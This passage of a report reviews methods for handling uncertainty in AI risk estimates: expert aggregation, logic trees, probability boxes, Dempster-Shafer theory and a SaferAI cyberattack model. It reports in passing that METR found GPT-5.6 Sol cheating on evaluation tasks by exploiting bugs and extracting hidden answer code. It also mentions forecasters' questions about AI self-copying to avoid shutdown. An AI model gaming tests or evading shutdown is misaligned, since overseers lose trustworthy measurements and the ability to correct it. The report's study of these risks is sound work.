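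Performance weighting has a good record, but it is easy to overstate. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports that Cooke's method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, but the comparison used Cooke's own scoring formula and the same seed questions used to set the weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites three studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. In *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), a Bayesian model that combined 11 experts scored higher than equal weights, but the comparison covered only 11 questions.

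The score also treats the seed questions as independent, but Calleo points out that they often share a cause, such as one economic shock that affects the same indicator in several countries. A single surprise can then make a calibrated expert look overconfident. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three studies of conflict, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 seed questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 questions above were worth only 12, the second expert's score would rise from 0.006 to about 0.06.

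The pace of AI progress would probably affect most seed questions about AI, so if progress were faster than expected one year, nearly every expert would look badly calibrated. Analysts could still write useful seed questions about attack rates or test results, but for catastrophes that have never happened, there are no answers to score against.

### Four ways to combine experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a disagreement too large for any method of combining forecasts to hide. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 participants for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 "sceptics" were mostly superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The 11 "concerned" participants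 were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others. The median forecast was initially 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned.

**Averaging the probabilities** gives (0.001 + 0.25) ÷ 2, or about 13%. **Averaging the log-odds** gives a much lower figure. The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), so the two groups' odds are about 0.001 and 0.333. Averaging their logarithms is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

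√(0.001 × 0.333) ≈ 0.018

This corresponds to a probability of about 1.8%, one seventh of the other average.

The right way to combine estimates depends on why the experts differ. The arithmetic mean is suitable when the analyst thinks one group is right and considers each equally likely to be. The geometric mean is suitable when the experts have all seen the same evidence but made independent errors in interpreting it, because those errors tend to cancel out.

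Averaging forecasts gives the wrong answer when experts have independent evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50%, each learns something different, and both arrive at 80%. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by four, so someone with both pieces would have odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. Averaging gives 80%. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) handles experts whose evidence partly overlaps by estimating how strongly each pair is correlated. It also estimates how overconfident each expert is and makes overconfident experts' forecasts less extreme.

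The geometric mean is more sensitive to extremely low forecasts. One sceptic's initial forecast was 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. If that replaced the sceptical forecast in the example, the geometric mean would fall from 1.8% to about 1 in 55,000, while the arithmetic mean would barely change. The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to who takes part. The project deliberately recruited 11 people for each side, so weighting participants equally reflects its recruitment, not the balance of informed opinion. With nine sceptics to every concerned participant, the arithmetic mean would be 2.6%.

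When experts give ranges instead of single numbers, an analyst can also average their percentiles or mix their distributions. To compare the results, suppose the sceptics' 90% interval runs from 0.01% to 1% and the concerned group's runs from 10% to 50%. These intervals are invented, but the medians are real.

| Rule | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average the percentiles | 13% | 5% to 26% |
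| Average the percentiles as log-odds | 1.8% | 0.3% to 9% |
| Mix the two distributions equally | 5% | 0.02% to 44% |

**Averaging percentiles** produces a range of average width, however far apart the experts are. In the first row, the averaged interval lies entirely above the sceptics' interval and only just includes the concerned group's median. In the second row, it excludes both groups' medians. Percentile averaging makes sense when experts hold roughly the same view and differ only in where they place their ranges.

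A **mixture** keeps the disagreement by picking one expert at random in each simulation run and drawing from that expert's distribution. The result has two humps, one for each group. Its mean is about 13.5%, close to the simple average of the two medians. Its median of 5% is misleading, because the mixture puts only a 5% probability on values between 1% and 10%. An analyst should show the two humps, or report each group's range beside the mixture. Dempster's rule, which combines evidence without requiring a single probability for each outcome, can also give odd results when experts conflict this sharply.

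When the model has several inputs, the result of a mixture depends on whether the simulation picks an expert once per run or separately for each input. Suppose one expert's medians for n, s and f are each three times the analyst's central values, and another's are each a third of them. If the simulation picks one expert for the whole run, the average of the two median rates is about 13.5 times the central rate. If it picks an expert separately for each input, the average is 4.6 times the central rate, because high values of one input no longer come with high values of the others. An expert who is pessimistic about one input is often pessimistic about the rest, so picking once per run is usually better.

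None of these rules removes an expert's overconfidence. A mixture of two overconfident experts' distributions may still be wide enough if the experts disagree, but if they agree, every rule produces a range that is too narrow.

### Why the two groups stayed apart

If the groups had differed because each lacked some of the other's evidence, discussion should have brought them together, but it barely did. After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result from an earlier, larger tournament, in which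 four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement between sceptics and concerned participants. They found moderate evidence against the first, that the groups had not engaged with each other's arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well.

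Different expectations for the next few years did not explain much of the disagreement either. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected an AI system to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts were closer, but both groups' forecasts were too late, and the result is little evidence about the probability of catastrophe by 2100.

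Much of the two groups' disagreement about 2100 is about timing. Both thought AI would very probably exceed human performance in most economically relevant fields by then (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). However, the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

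Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that go beyond AI. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, similarly traces disagreement about existential risk to different beliefs about causes.

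These findings count against the geometric mean. By the end, the groups had seen much the same evidence but interpreted it in systematically different ways, and averaging does not cancel systematic differences. The mixture fits the findings better, because each group was in effect using a different model of how AI will develop. The analyst still has to decide how much weight each model deserves.

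### Logic trees

Earthquake analysts have faced the same question for decades. The area around a nuclear plant may have had no large earthquake in recorded history, so analysts have several competing models of where the faults are, how large an earthquake they could produce and how quickly shaking weakens with distance. In a **logic tree**, each of these questions is a branching point and each model is a branch with a weight, and the weights at each point add up to 1. The analyst calculates a hazard curve for every path through the tree and weights it by the product of the weights along the path. With three models at each of four points, there are 81 paths, and the results form a weighted family of curves like the one from a two-loop simulation.

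The weights come from a formal procedure that the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published in 1997. The committee's sponsors included the NRC and EPRI, and the National Academies' earthquake panel reviewed the procedure. It aims to represent the "centre, body and range" of the views that informed specialists would hold: the best-supported values, the spread around them, and the less favoured values that are still defensible. Later NRC guidance refers instead to technically defensible interpretations, which makes it clearer that the weights are not a count of votes. In the more elaborate SSHAC studies, proponents argue for a particular model, and evaluators weigh all the models, including their own. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had a role close to that of proponents. They summarised the other side's arguments, but each then forecast their own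 probability, not the distribution of defensible ones.

The illustrative model can include a small logic tree with two branches. In the first, with weight 0.7, misuse attempts are independent. In the second, with weight 0.3, someone publishes a way around the safeguards and there are ten times as many attempts.

| | Median of r | 90% interval | Mean of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 0.01 | 0.0004 to 0.23 | 0.06 |
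| Published method | 0.1 | 0.004 to 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Weighted tree | 0.02 | 0.0006 to 0.8 | 0.23 |

The less likely branch contributes about four fifths of the weighted mean. Lowering its weight from 0.3 to 0.1 would halve the mean to about 0.12, so the mean depends heavily on a weight set by judgement.

Some analysts object to weights because a weight is easy to interpret as the probability that a model is true. Every model is an approximation, and the best one may not be in the tree. The alternative is to present the models side by side without weights, as in the first two rows of the table, so readers can see which assumption matters. Jackson and colleagues note that work on catastrophic AI risk mostly takes this approach, exploring several scenarios without giving them explicit probabilities.

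A side-by-side table of the models' results leaves a decision-maker who needs one answer to weigh the models, usually with less knowledge than the analyst and without recording how. Weights are worth giving when specialists can defend them and every model produces a full distribution. Otherwise, a weighted average adds precision that the evidence does not support, and the table represents the evidence more accurately.

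### When the scoring rule matters more than the data

An evaluation from June 2026 shows that model uncertainty can be much larger than parameter uncertainty. METR measures an AI model's **time horizon**, the length of tasks, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

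| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The interval in the first row expresses parameter uncertainty, since METR takes the scoring rule as given and estimates how far the result could vary with the available data. The interval's upper end is eight times its lower end, but changing the scoring rule multiplies the estimate by more than 20, to nearly seven times the top of the interval. Someone who saw only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" would not know how much the estimate depends on the scoring rule.

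Modelling choices do not always matter this much. Three months earlier, METR had tested about a dozen ways of fitting a curve to the results of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model at the time. Across the reasonable methods, the estimated time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and generally stayed inside the published interval. The choice of test tasks mattered more, often changing the estimate by a factor of two in either direction, and the interval already included that uncertainty. Excluding the publicly available tasks cut the estimate from 12 hours to about 7.

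A logic tree over the scoring rules would not work well for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's tasks are all shorter than about 30 hours, so the two higher estimates extrapolate beyond the test, and the highest has no interval to put on a branch. The scoring rules also treat cheating attempts differently. Counting an attempt as a failure implies that the model could not have done the task honestly, which may be false. Counting it as a success implies that it could have, although finding a hidden answer doesn't show this. Discarding it avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

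METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks. An analyst who needs a time horizon for a risk model could use the same evidence to give less credence to the highest figure, but should still show how the final risk changes under the other two.

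## What can be done when no single distribution fits the evidence?

An analyst who knows only that a quantity lies between two limits must still choose a distribution for it before a simulation can sample values. The uniform distribution is a common choice, but any guessed distribution adds an unsupported assumption about which values are likely. Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, objected that even two-loop simulation, which separates chance from ignorance, often requires assumptions that the analyst cannot justify.

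In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) asked a mailing list for risk analysts for the product of two numbers, one between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5, with nothing else known about them. About two thirds of the 55 people who replied multiplied the endpoints and answered 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third preferred a probabilistic method, usually drawing both numbers from uniform distributions. That simulation gives the same limits but puts only a 2.6% probability on the top seventh of the range, although nothing in the problem implies that high products are rare. If high values cause harm, this error understates the risk.

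The results of a uniform distribution, which is meant to be neutral, also depend on whether the analyst applies it to a quantity or to its logarithm. Suppose the company in the illustrative model knows only that s, the chance of getting past its safeguards, is between 0.001 and 0.1. A uniform distribution for s puts a 91% probability on values above 0.01, but a uniform distribution for the logarithm of s puts 50% there. If the analyst treats n and f in the same way, with their 90% intervals as limits, the mean of r is 0.28 serious incidents a year with uniform distributions and 0.043 with uniform logarithms, a more than sixfold difference.

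### Intervals

The simplest alternative is interval analysis, which carries only the limits of each input through the calculation. In the illustrative model, it gives the earlier range of 0.00005 to 2 serious incidents a year, while the simulation gives 0.0004 to 0.23. The simulation gives a narrower range because it assumes the inputs are independent and lognormal. An analyst who can defend both assumptions should use the simulation.

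Interval analysis assumes that the limits are firm. Here they are the ends of 90% intervals, so each input has a 10% chance of lying outside its range. The chance that all three lie inside could be as low as 70%, if no two ever miss together. Firm limits are usually much wider. The only indisputable limits on s and f are 0 and 1, which allow any rate from zero up to the number of attempts. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, warn that the most extreme value on record may be far from the most extreme possible value.

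### Probability boxes

Analysts often know more about a quantity than its limits but too little to specify a full distribution. A **probability box**, or p-box, represents this partial knowledge with two cumulative curves. A cumulative curve shows the probability that the quantity is at or below each value. The p-box contains every distribution whose cumulative curve stays between these two.

Suppose the analyst accepts the medians in the illustrative model and treats the ends of the 90% intervals as firm limits, but assumes nothing about the shapes of the distributions. Half the probability for s then lies between 0.001 and 0.01 and half between 0.01 and 0.1. Splitting n and f at their medians as well gives eight combinations of lower and upper halves. If the inputs are independent, each combination has a probability of 1/8, and interval analysis gives the limits of r within it. When all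 three inputs are in their upper halves, for example, r is between 20 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.01 and 80 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2. In four of the eight combinations, r can exceed 0.1, or one serious incident per decade, but it does not have to in any of them. The probability that r exceeds 0.1 is therefore between 0 and 50%.

| What the analyst assumes | Probability that r exceeds 0.1 | Mean of r |
|---|---|---|
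| Lognormal shapes, independent inputs | 11% | 0.06 |
| Limits and medians, independent inputs | 0 to 50% | 0.002 to 0.41 |
| Limits and medians, any dependence | 0 to 75% | 0.0008 to 1.0 |
| Limits only | 0 to 100% | 0.00005 to 2 |

The 75% in the third row is an upper bound. Each input is in its upper half with probability 50%, so on average 1.5 of the three are. For r to exceed 0.1, at least two must be, and the probability of that is at most 1.5/2, or 75%.

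Ferson gives an example in which only the dependence is unknown. Two quantities have known lognormal distributions with medians of 2 and 5. The probability that their product exceeds 14 is 6.5% if they are independent, but could be anywhere from 0 to 25% if their dependence is unknown. Simulating every correlation from −1 to 1, as some analysts do, doesn't cover all the possibilities, because a correlation describes only one kind of relationship, and two quantities can have a correlation of zero without being independent.

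The bounds rest on inequalities that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet published in 1935. For any two events E and F,

max(0, P(E) + P(F) − 1) ≤ P(E and F) ≤ min(P(E), P(F))

If each of two safeguards misses 2.7% of attacks, the share of attacks that get past both is between 0 and 2.7%, however the safeguards are related. Assuming their misses are independent gives 0.07%.

P-boxes can also bound the probability of extreme losses when the shape of a fat tail is unknown. Suppose an expert knows only that the average loss per incident is $1 million. Since losses are never negative, at most 1% of incidents can cost $100 million or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above $1 million. The Pareto distribution in the earlier example gave about one incident in 5,200, but the analyst had to choose α to get that figure. Ferson and colleagues add that the method may still work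 when the underlying process changes over time and has no fixed distribution, as may happen when attackers learn.

### Evidence theory and the die with three unseen faces

**Evidence theory**, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, can assign probability to a set of values without dividing it among them. For example, each of the eight combinations above has a probability of 1/8 that applies to a range of r. The **Belief** in a claim is the total probability of the sets in which every value satisfies the claim, and its **Plausibility** is the total probability of the sets in which at least one value does. If the inputs are independent, the claim that r exceeds 0.1 has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 50%.

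Lohn's CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) proposes using Belief and Plausibility for AI catastrophes. To show how much a precise figure can leave unknown, Lohn cites a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Even with that figure, nobody knows how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would defer to an AI system.

His main example is a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces must have a star, so the Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. At most four faces can have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If they had to give a single probability, they might reasonably say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces they have seen.

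Lohn writes an assessment as a triplet (C, N, I), where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1. Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. For the die, the triplet is (1/6, 2/6, 3/6). He converts a triplet to a probability with the formula

p = C ÷ (C + N)

Very different triplets can give the same probability. Both (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) give 0.25, which was the concerned group's median initial forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. An expert with the first triplet claims no ignorance and gives catastrophe a Plausibility of 0.25, while an expert with the second has almost no evidence either way and gives it a Plausibility of 0.997. A policymaker who hears only "25%" cannot tell which of these positions an expert holds.

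Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could have had the same Belief in catastrophe. The triplet (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) gives the sceptics' 0.1%, and (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) gives the concerned group's 25%. The groups would then agree on the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and how much is unknown. Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest different Beliefs, but nobody asked them the extra question that would have shown whether their Beliefs differed.

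The conversion formula is the weakest part of the scheme because it leaves out I, the ignorance term. It converts (0.001, 0, 0.999), which records very little evidence for catastrophe and none against, to a probability of 1. Splitting I equally between the two outcomes would avoid this, but (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) would then give about 0.5 instead of 0.25. The triplets record information that a single probability omits, but whether two experts assign the same probability depends on the formula.

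### Combining experts with Belief and Plausibility

Dempster's rule combines independent sources of evidence. Lohn illustrates the problem of conflicting evidence with a courtroom example in which Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. They cannot both be reliable, which rules out a case that would otherwise have a 60% probability. That leaves the cases where only Peacock is reliable (20%), only Scarlett is (15%) and neither is (5%). Dempster's rule rescales these to add up to 100%, so the Belief that Mustard is guilty is 50%, the Belief that Plum is guilty is 37.5%, and the remaining 12.5% is ignorance. Yager's rule, a later alternative, counts the impossible 60% as ignorance, so the Beliefs stay at 20% and 15%.

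Lohn then combines two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The result depends heavily on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80%.

| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
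| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

In the first row, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so their evidence for it accumulates to 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32. In the second row, each expert brings independent evidence that catastrophe is unlikely, so the combined figure is lower than either expert's own. For the last three rows, the analyst multiplies each expert's certainties by 0.3 and counts the other 0.7 as ignorance.

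Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the experts' triplets, entry by entry, and rescales the result. Lohn recommends it when experts rely on the same evidence, because Dempster's and Yager's rules would count that evidence twice.

The rules can give varied and sometimes paradoxical results, which Lohn calls an important shortcoming. He also warns that when sources conflict, Belief and Plausibility may not be lower and upper bounds on a probability. Experts may estimate them less accurately than probabilities because they have had less practice. They may also estimate them more accurately, if judging a source's reliability is easier than judging whether its claim is true. Lohn bases his case on clearer communication, not accuracy. He proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and, separately, that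 it will not.

### Possibility theory and sets of probabilities

**Possibility theory** works with nested ranges at several levels of confidence. Suppose an expert is 50% confident that s is between 0.004 and 0.025 and 90% confident that it is between 0.001 and 0.1. Then s has at most a 50% chance of exceeding 0.025 and at most a 10% chance of exceeding 0.1. A lognormal distribution with the same ranges gives 25% and 5%, because it assumes that s is as likely to lie below each range as above it. Chojnacki and colleagues, at the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, use such nested ranges for unknown inputs and run an interval analysis on them for each random draw of the inputs that vary by chance.

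**Imprecise probability**, which the statistician Peter Walley set out in 1991, replaces a single distribution with a set of them. The analyst calculates the result for every distribution in the set and reports the lowest and highest. Walley defined the bounds as prices for a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for. For Lohn's die, a cautious person might buy at up to 17 cents and sell at no less than 67 cents. Kyburg's argument that a bettor must use the mean applies to someone who will buy and sell at a single price, and Walley saw nothing irrational in a gap between the buying and selling prices.

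New data narrow the set. For example, the set of all Beta(a, b) priors in which a and b add up to 2 allows any initial estimate between 0 and 1. After AISI's result of 3 completed attacks in 10 runs, the estimated completion rate is between 3/12 and 5/12, or 25% to 42%. After 30 completions in 100 runs, it would be between 29% and 31%. The set has to be wide enough to begin with, though, because if every prior in it gives some value a probability of zero, no amount of data will raise that probability.

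Chowdhary and Dupuis start with a best guess and include every distribution within a fixed distance of it. They measure distance by relative entropy, which expresses how strongly an observation from an alternative distribution would favour that alternative over the best guess, on average. In the illustrative model, the blended chance of at least one serious incident next year is 4.4%. If the set extends to a relative entropy of 0.1, that chance could be as high as 16%. At this distance, one year's result favours the alternative by an average factor of about 1.1, so the company would need many years of data to rule it out. Chowdhary and Dupuis suggest that regulators and companies negotiate the best guess and the size of the set before anyone collects data, which would make it harder for either side to adjust them to suit the result.

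### Is probability enough?

O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. On this view, a distribution can represent any state of knowledge, including near-total ignorance, and the difficulty is in obtaining one from an expert. In the case of Lohn's die, a Bayesian could start with a uniform prior for the share of stars and update on the three faces seen. The whole die then has one star with a probability of 29%, two with 34%, three with 26% and four with 11%, and the chance that the next roll shows a star is about 37%. This distribution covers Lohn's whole range and gives the probability of each possibility within it.

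Critics reply that the 29% and the 11% come from the prior, and that nothing on the three visible faces supports a uniform prior more than, say, a belief that dice makers usually add only one star. Bayesians answer that real experts nearly always know something more, and that the analyst should ask about it. O'Hagan and Oakley, responding to challenge problems from a 2002 workshop in Albuquerque on how to express uncertain expert knowledge, thought the problems did not represent the information that experts can realistically give. Ferson conceded that analysts usually know more than a minimum and a maximum, but thought that some ignorance remains in virtually every real problem.

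Bayesians accept that elicitation is hard. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) point out that the few percentiles an expert gives do not determine one distribution. Analysts usually fit a convenient family, such as the lognormal, and ignore the many other distributions that would fit. Their earlier paper stays within probability theory and uses a Bayesian method to quantify the imprecision in experts' statements. Dependence between quantities is harder to handle, and in a later article on making elicitation rigorous, O'Hagan describes eliciting a joint distribution for several quantities as a challenge for all the leading protocols. The case for bounds is strongest for dependence, because an analyst can calculate the effect of not knowing it without asking anyone about it.

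Ferson also objects to mixing an analyst's personal beliefs with scientific evidence. He acknowledges that most probability theorists treat probability as a degree of belief, but he thinks risk analysis for public health should estimate how often harm occurs. His concern is reasonable when the analyst works for the company whose product is being assessed. But his approach offers little help with unprecedented catastrophes, which have no record of frequencies, so the only firm limits on their probability are 0 and 1.

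### When Dempster's rule goes wrong

Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, criticised the results Dempster's rule gives when sources conflict sharply. Ferson and colleagues illustrate the problem with numbers. One source puts 99.9% on a value between 1 and 2, and 0.1% on a value between 3 and 4. The other puts 99.9% on a value between 5 and 6, and 0.1% on a value between 3 and 4. Both consider 3 to 4 very unlikely, but Dempster's rule gives it 100% because it is the only range that neither source rules out. The rule discards the conflict, which is 99.9999% of the total, and scales up the remaining one part in a million.

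Yager's rule treats the conflict between sources as ignorance, so the analyst learns little except that the sources are incompatible. Defenders of Dempster's rule can point out that a Bayesian with independent evidence would multiply the two sources' probabilities, rescale them and get the same odd result. The problem may therefore lie in the inputs, since each source claims that the other's favoured range is impossible. If the analyst treats each source as only 99% reliable, Dempster's rule gives a more sensible result, with about 49.7% for each favoured range and 0.1% for the range from 3 to 4. Daniel, a researcher in Prague, lists the reliability of sources, their dependence and the conflicts between them among the frequently misunderstood aspects of combining beliefs. Analysts should therefore allow for unreliable sources before they apply the rule, and avoid it when experts rely on the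 same evidence.

### Bounds too wide to guide a choice

A company that will tolerate at most 0.1 serious incidents a year learns little from a range of 0.00005 to 2. Combining the ranges of several experts can make the result even less useful. Ferson and colleagues describe one way to combine them, the envelope, which covers every source's range and is suitable when at least one source is right but the analyst does not know which. A single expert who gives an extremely wide range then determines the combined result. Kutej and Rass collected about 370 publications on uncertainty in risk management and report that probabilistic methods still predominate and that organisations in many fields have made limited use of the alternatives.

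Wide bounds are sometimes enough for a decision. If the company restricted access enough to cut attempts by 99%, the upper end of the range would fall from 2 to 0.02. The company could then release the system without choosing any distributions, provided it trusted the bounds.

Bounds that do not settle a decision can still show which assumption it depends on. Suppose the company will release the system only if the probability that r exceeds 0.1 is below 15%. The simulation gives 11%, so the system passes. Without assuming lognormal shapes, the probability could be as high as 50%, even if the inputs are independent. The decision therefore depends on the shapes, and the company can look for evidence about them, for example by testing whether bypass rates near 10% are realistic.

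A Bayesian would add that the company must eventually release the system or withhold it, and that either choice implies a view about how likely the high rates are. The company can choose without stating that view by using a decision rule for sets of probabilities, such as planning for the worst distribution in the set. But the choice of rule is still a judgement about how to treat ignorance, and the company should have to defend it as it would a prior.

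## How have published AI risk models treated their uncertainty?

Murray and colleagues noted that imprecise probability and evidence theory can require a lot of computation, and chose ordinary probability distributions with Monte Carlo simulation for their AI risk models. The December 2025 study of AI-assisted cyberattacks led by SaferAI applies that method. Other analysts have used coarse bands or multiplied single probabilities in a chain. These choices determine which uncertainties a reader can see in the result.

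### Nine scenarios, one loop

The cyber study models nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and an attack method. The selection, from several hundred possible combinations, favours attacks that have been common in the past, are realistic and seem likely to benefit from AI. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to intelligence services stealing secrets. In each, the expected annual loss is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack, with the steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics.

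The team first estimated each factor without AI. It then asked how the factor would change if attackers had full access to an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 problems in the style of hacking contests, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The results cover the best AI systems of October 2025 and a hypothetical system that can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

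Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, covering five benchmark tasks for each of ten factors, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion. For the other scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

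Murray and colleagues fitted a Beta distribution to each estimated probability. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used the **PERT distribution**, a Beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b, with a most likely value m and the mean

μ = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

A PERT distribution with a fitted minimum of 10 attackers, a most likely value of 20 and a maximum of 200 has a mean of about 48, because the long upper range pulls it up. The simulation can never draw a value above the maximum, so a PERT distribution for damage per attack cannot have a fat tail.

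Each simulation run picks one of the nine experts at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. Each expert supplies a ninth of the runs in the resulting mixture, which gives outliers a lot of influence over the upper end. If one expert's results all lay above everyone else's, the mixture's 95th percentile would be close to that expert's median.

Murray and colleagues left out two-loop simulation, among other extensions, to keep their method simple, and they say it would be compatible with their structure. Whether the omission matters depends on the scenario. If attackers succeed about 1,000 times a year and the attacks are independent, chance moves the annual count by only about 5% either way, far less than the uncertainty about the rate. For sabotage of large infrastructure, the expected number of successes might be 0.5 a year. About 61% of years would then have no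 successes, and the expected annual loss would not resemble the loss in any actual year.

### More capable AI, wider ranges

The spread of total risk grows almost uniformly across the nine scenarios as AI capability rises. Some of this growth is appropriate, since nobody has observed attackers using an AI system that solves every benchmark task.

The spread comes mainly from the human experts' estimates of quantities, on which they disagreed much more than on probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that a probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how far experts can differ, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The stable disagreement about probabilities is therefore only weak evidence that experts understand them better.

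The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group mean. Its coherence score was the rank correlation between range width and distance from the mean. Scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Experts with scores near 0.08 gave ranges about as wide for unusual estimates as for conventional ones.

A high score does not show that an expert is calibrated, because the whole group could be wrong. An expert with good reasons for an unusual view would score badly. For quantities, part of the correlation may also be arithmetic, because someone who gives a very large number will usually give a wide range around it, and very large numbers are far from the mean.

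Some answers were odd. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, regardless of difficulty. With nine experts, each of these answers affects a ninth of the simulation.

### Simulated experts

For the ransomware scenario, the team could compare the answers of experts simulated by a language model with those of human experts. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and by at most 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were often lower than the human experts', by as much as 70%. If the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% too low, their product would be too low by a factor of about 37. In places, the human experts' answers implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'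 answers did.

The simulated experts also differed less from one another. This could reflect real agreement, but the five were personas of one model and shared the same training, so the narrow spread is probably weak evidence of how much is known.

The human answers also gave a more skewed distribution of total risk, with a mean above the 75th percentile. In a lognormal distribution, this happens when the 95th percentile is more than about nine times the median. As AI capability rose, the upper tail of the human distribution became heavier relative to its middle, but the simulated experts' tail followed no clear pattern. Eight of the nine scenarios therefore rely on simulated estimates that did not reproduce the human experts' growing uncertainty.

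This problem affected the averages too. In two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell when attackers gained the AI of October 2025. The written reasons included the possibility that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the model had also replaced wide, skewed baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetric ones, which lowers the mean by itself. For example, if damage per attack is lognormal with a median of $1 million, cutting the 95th percentile from ten times the median to three times, with the median fixed, lowers the mean from about $2.7 million to $1.25 million.

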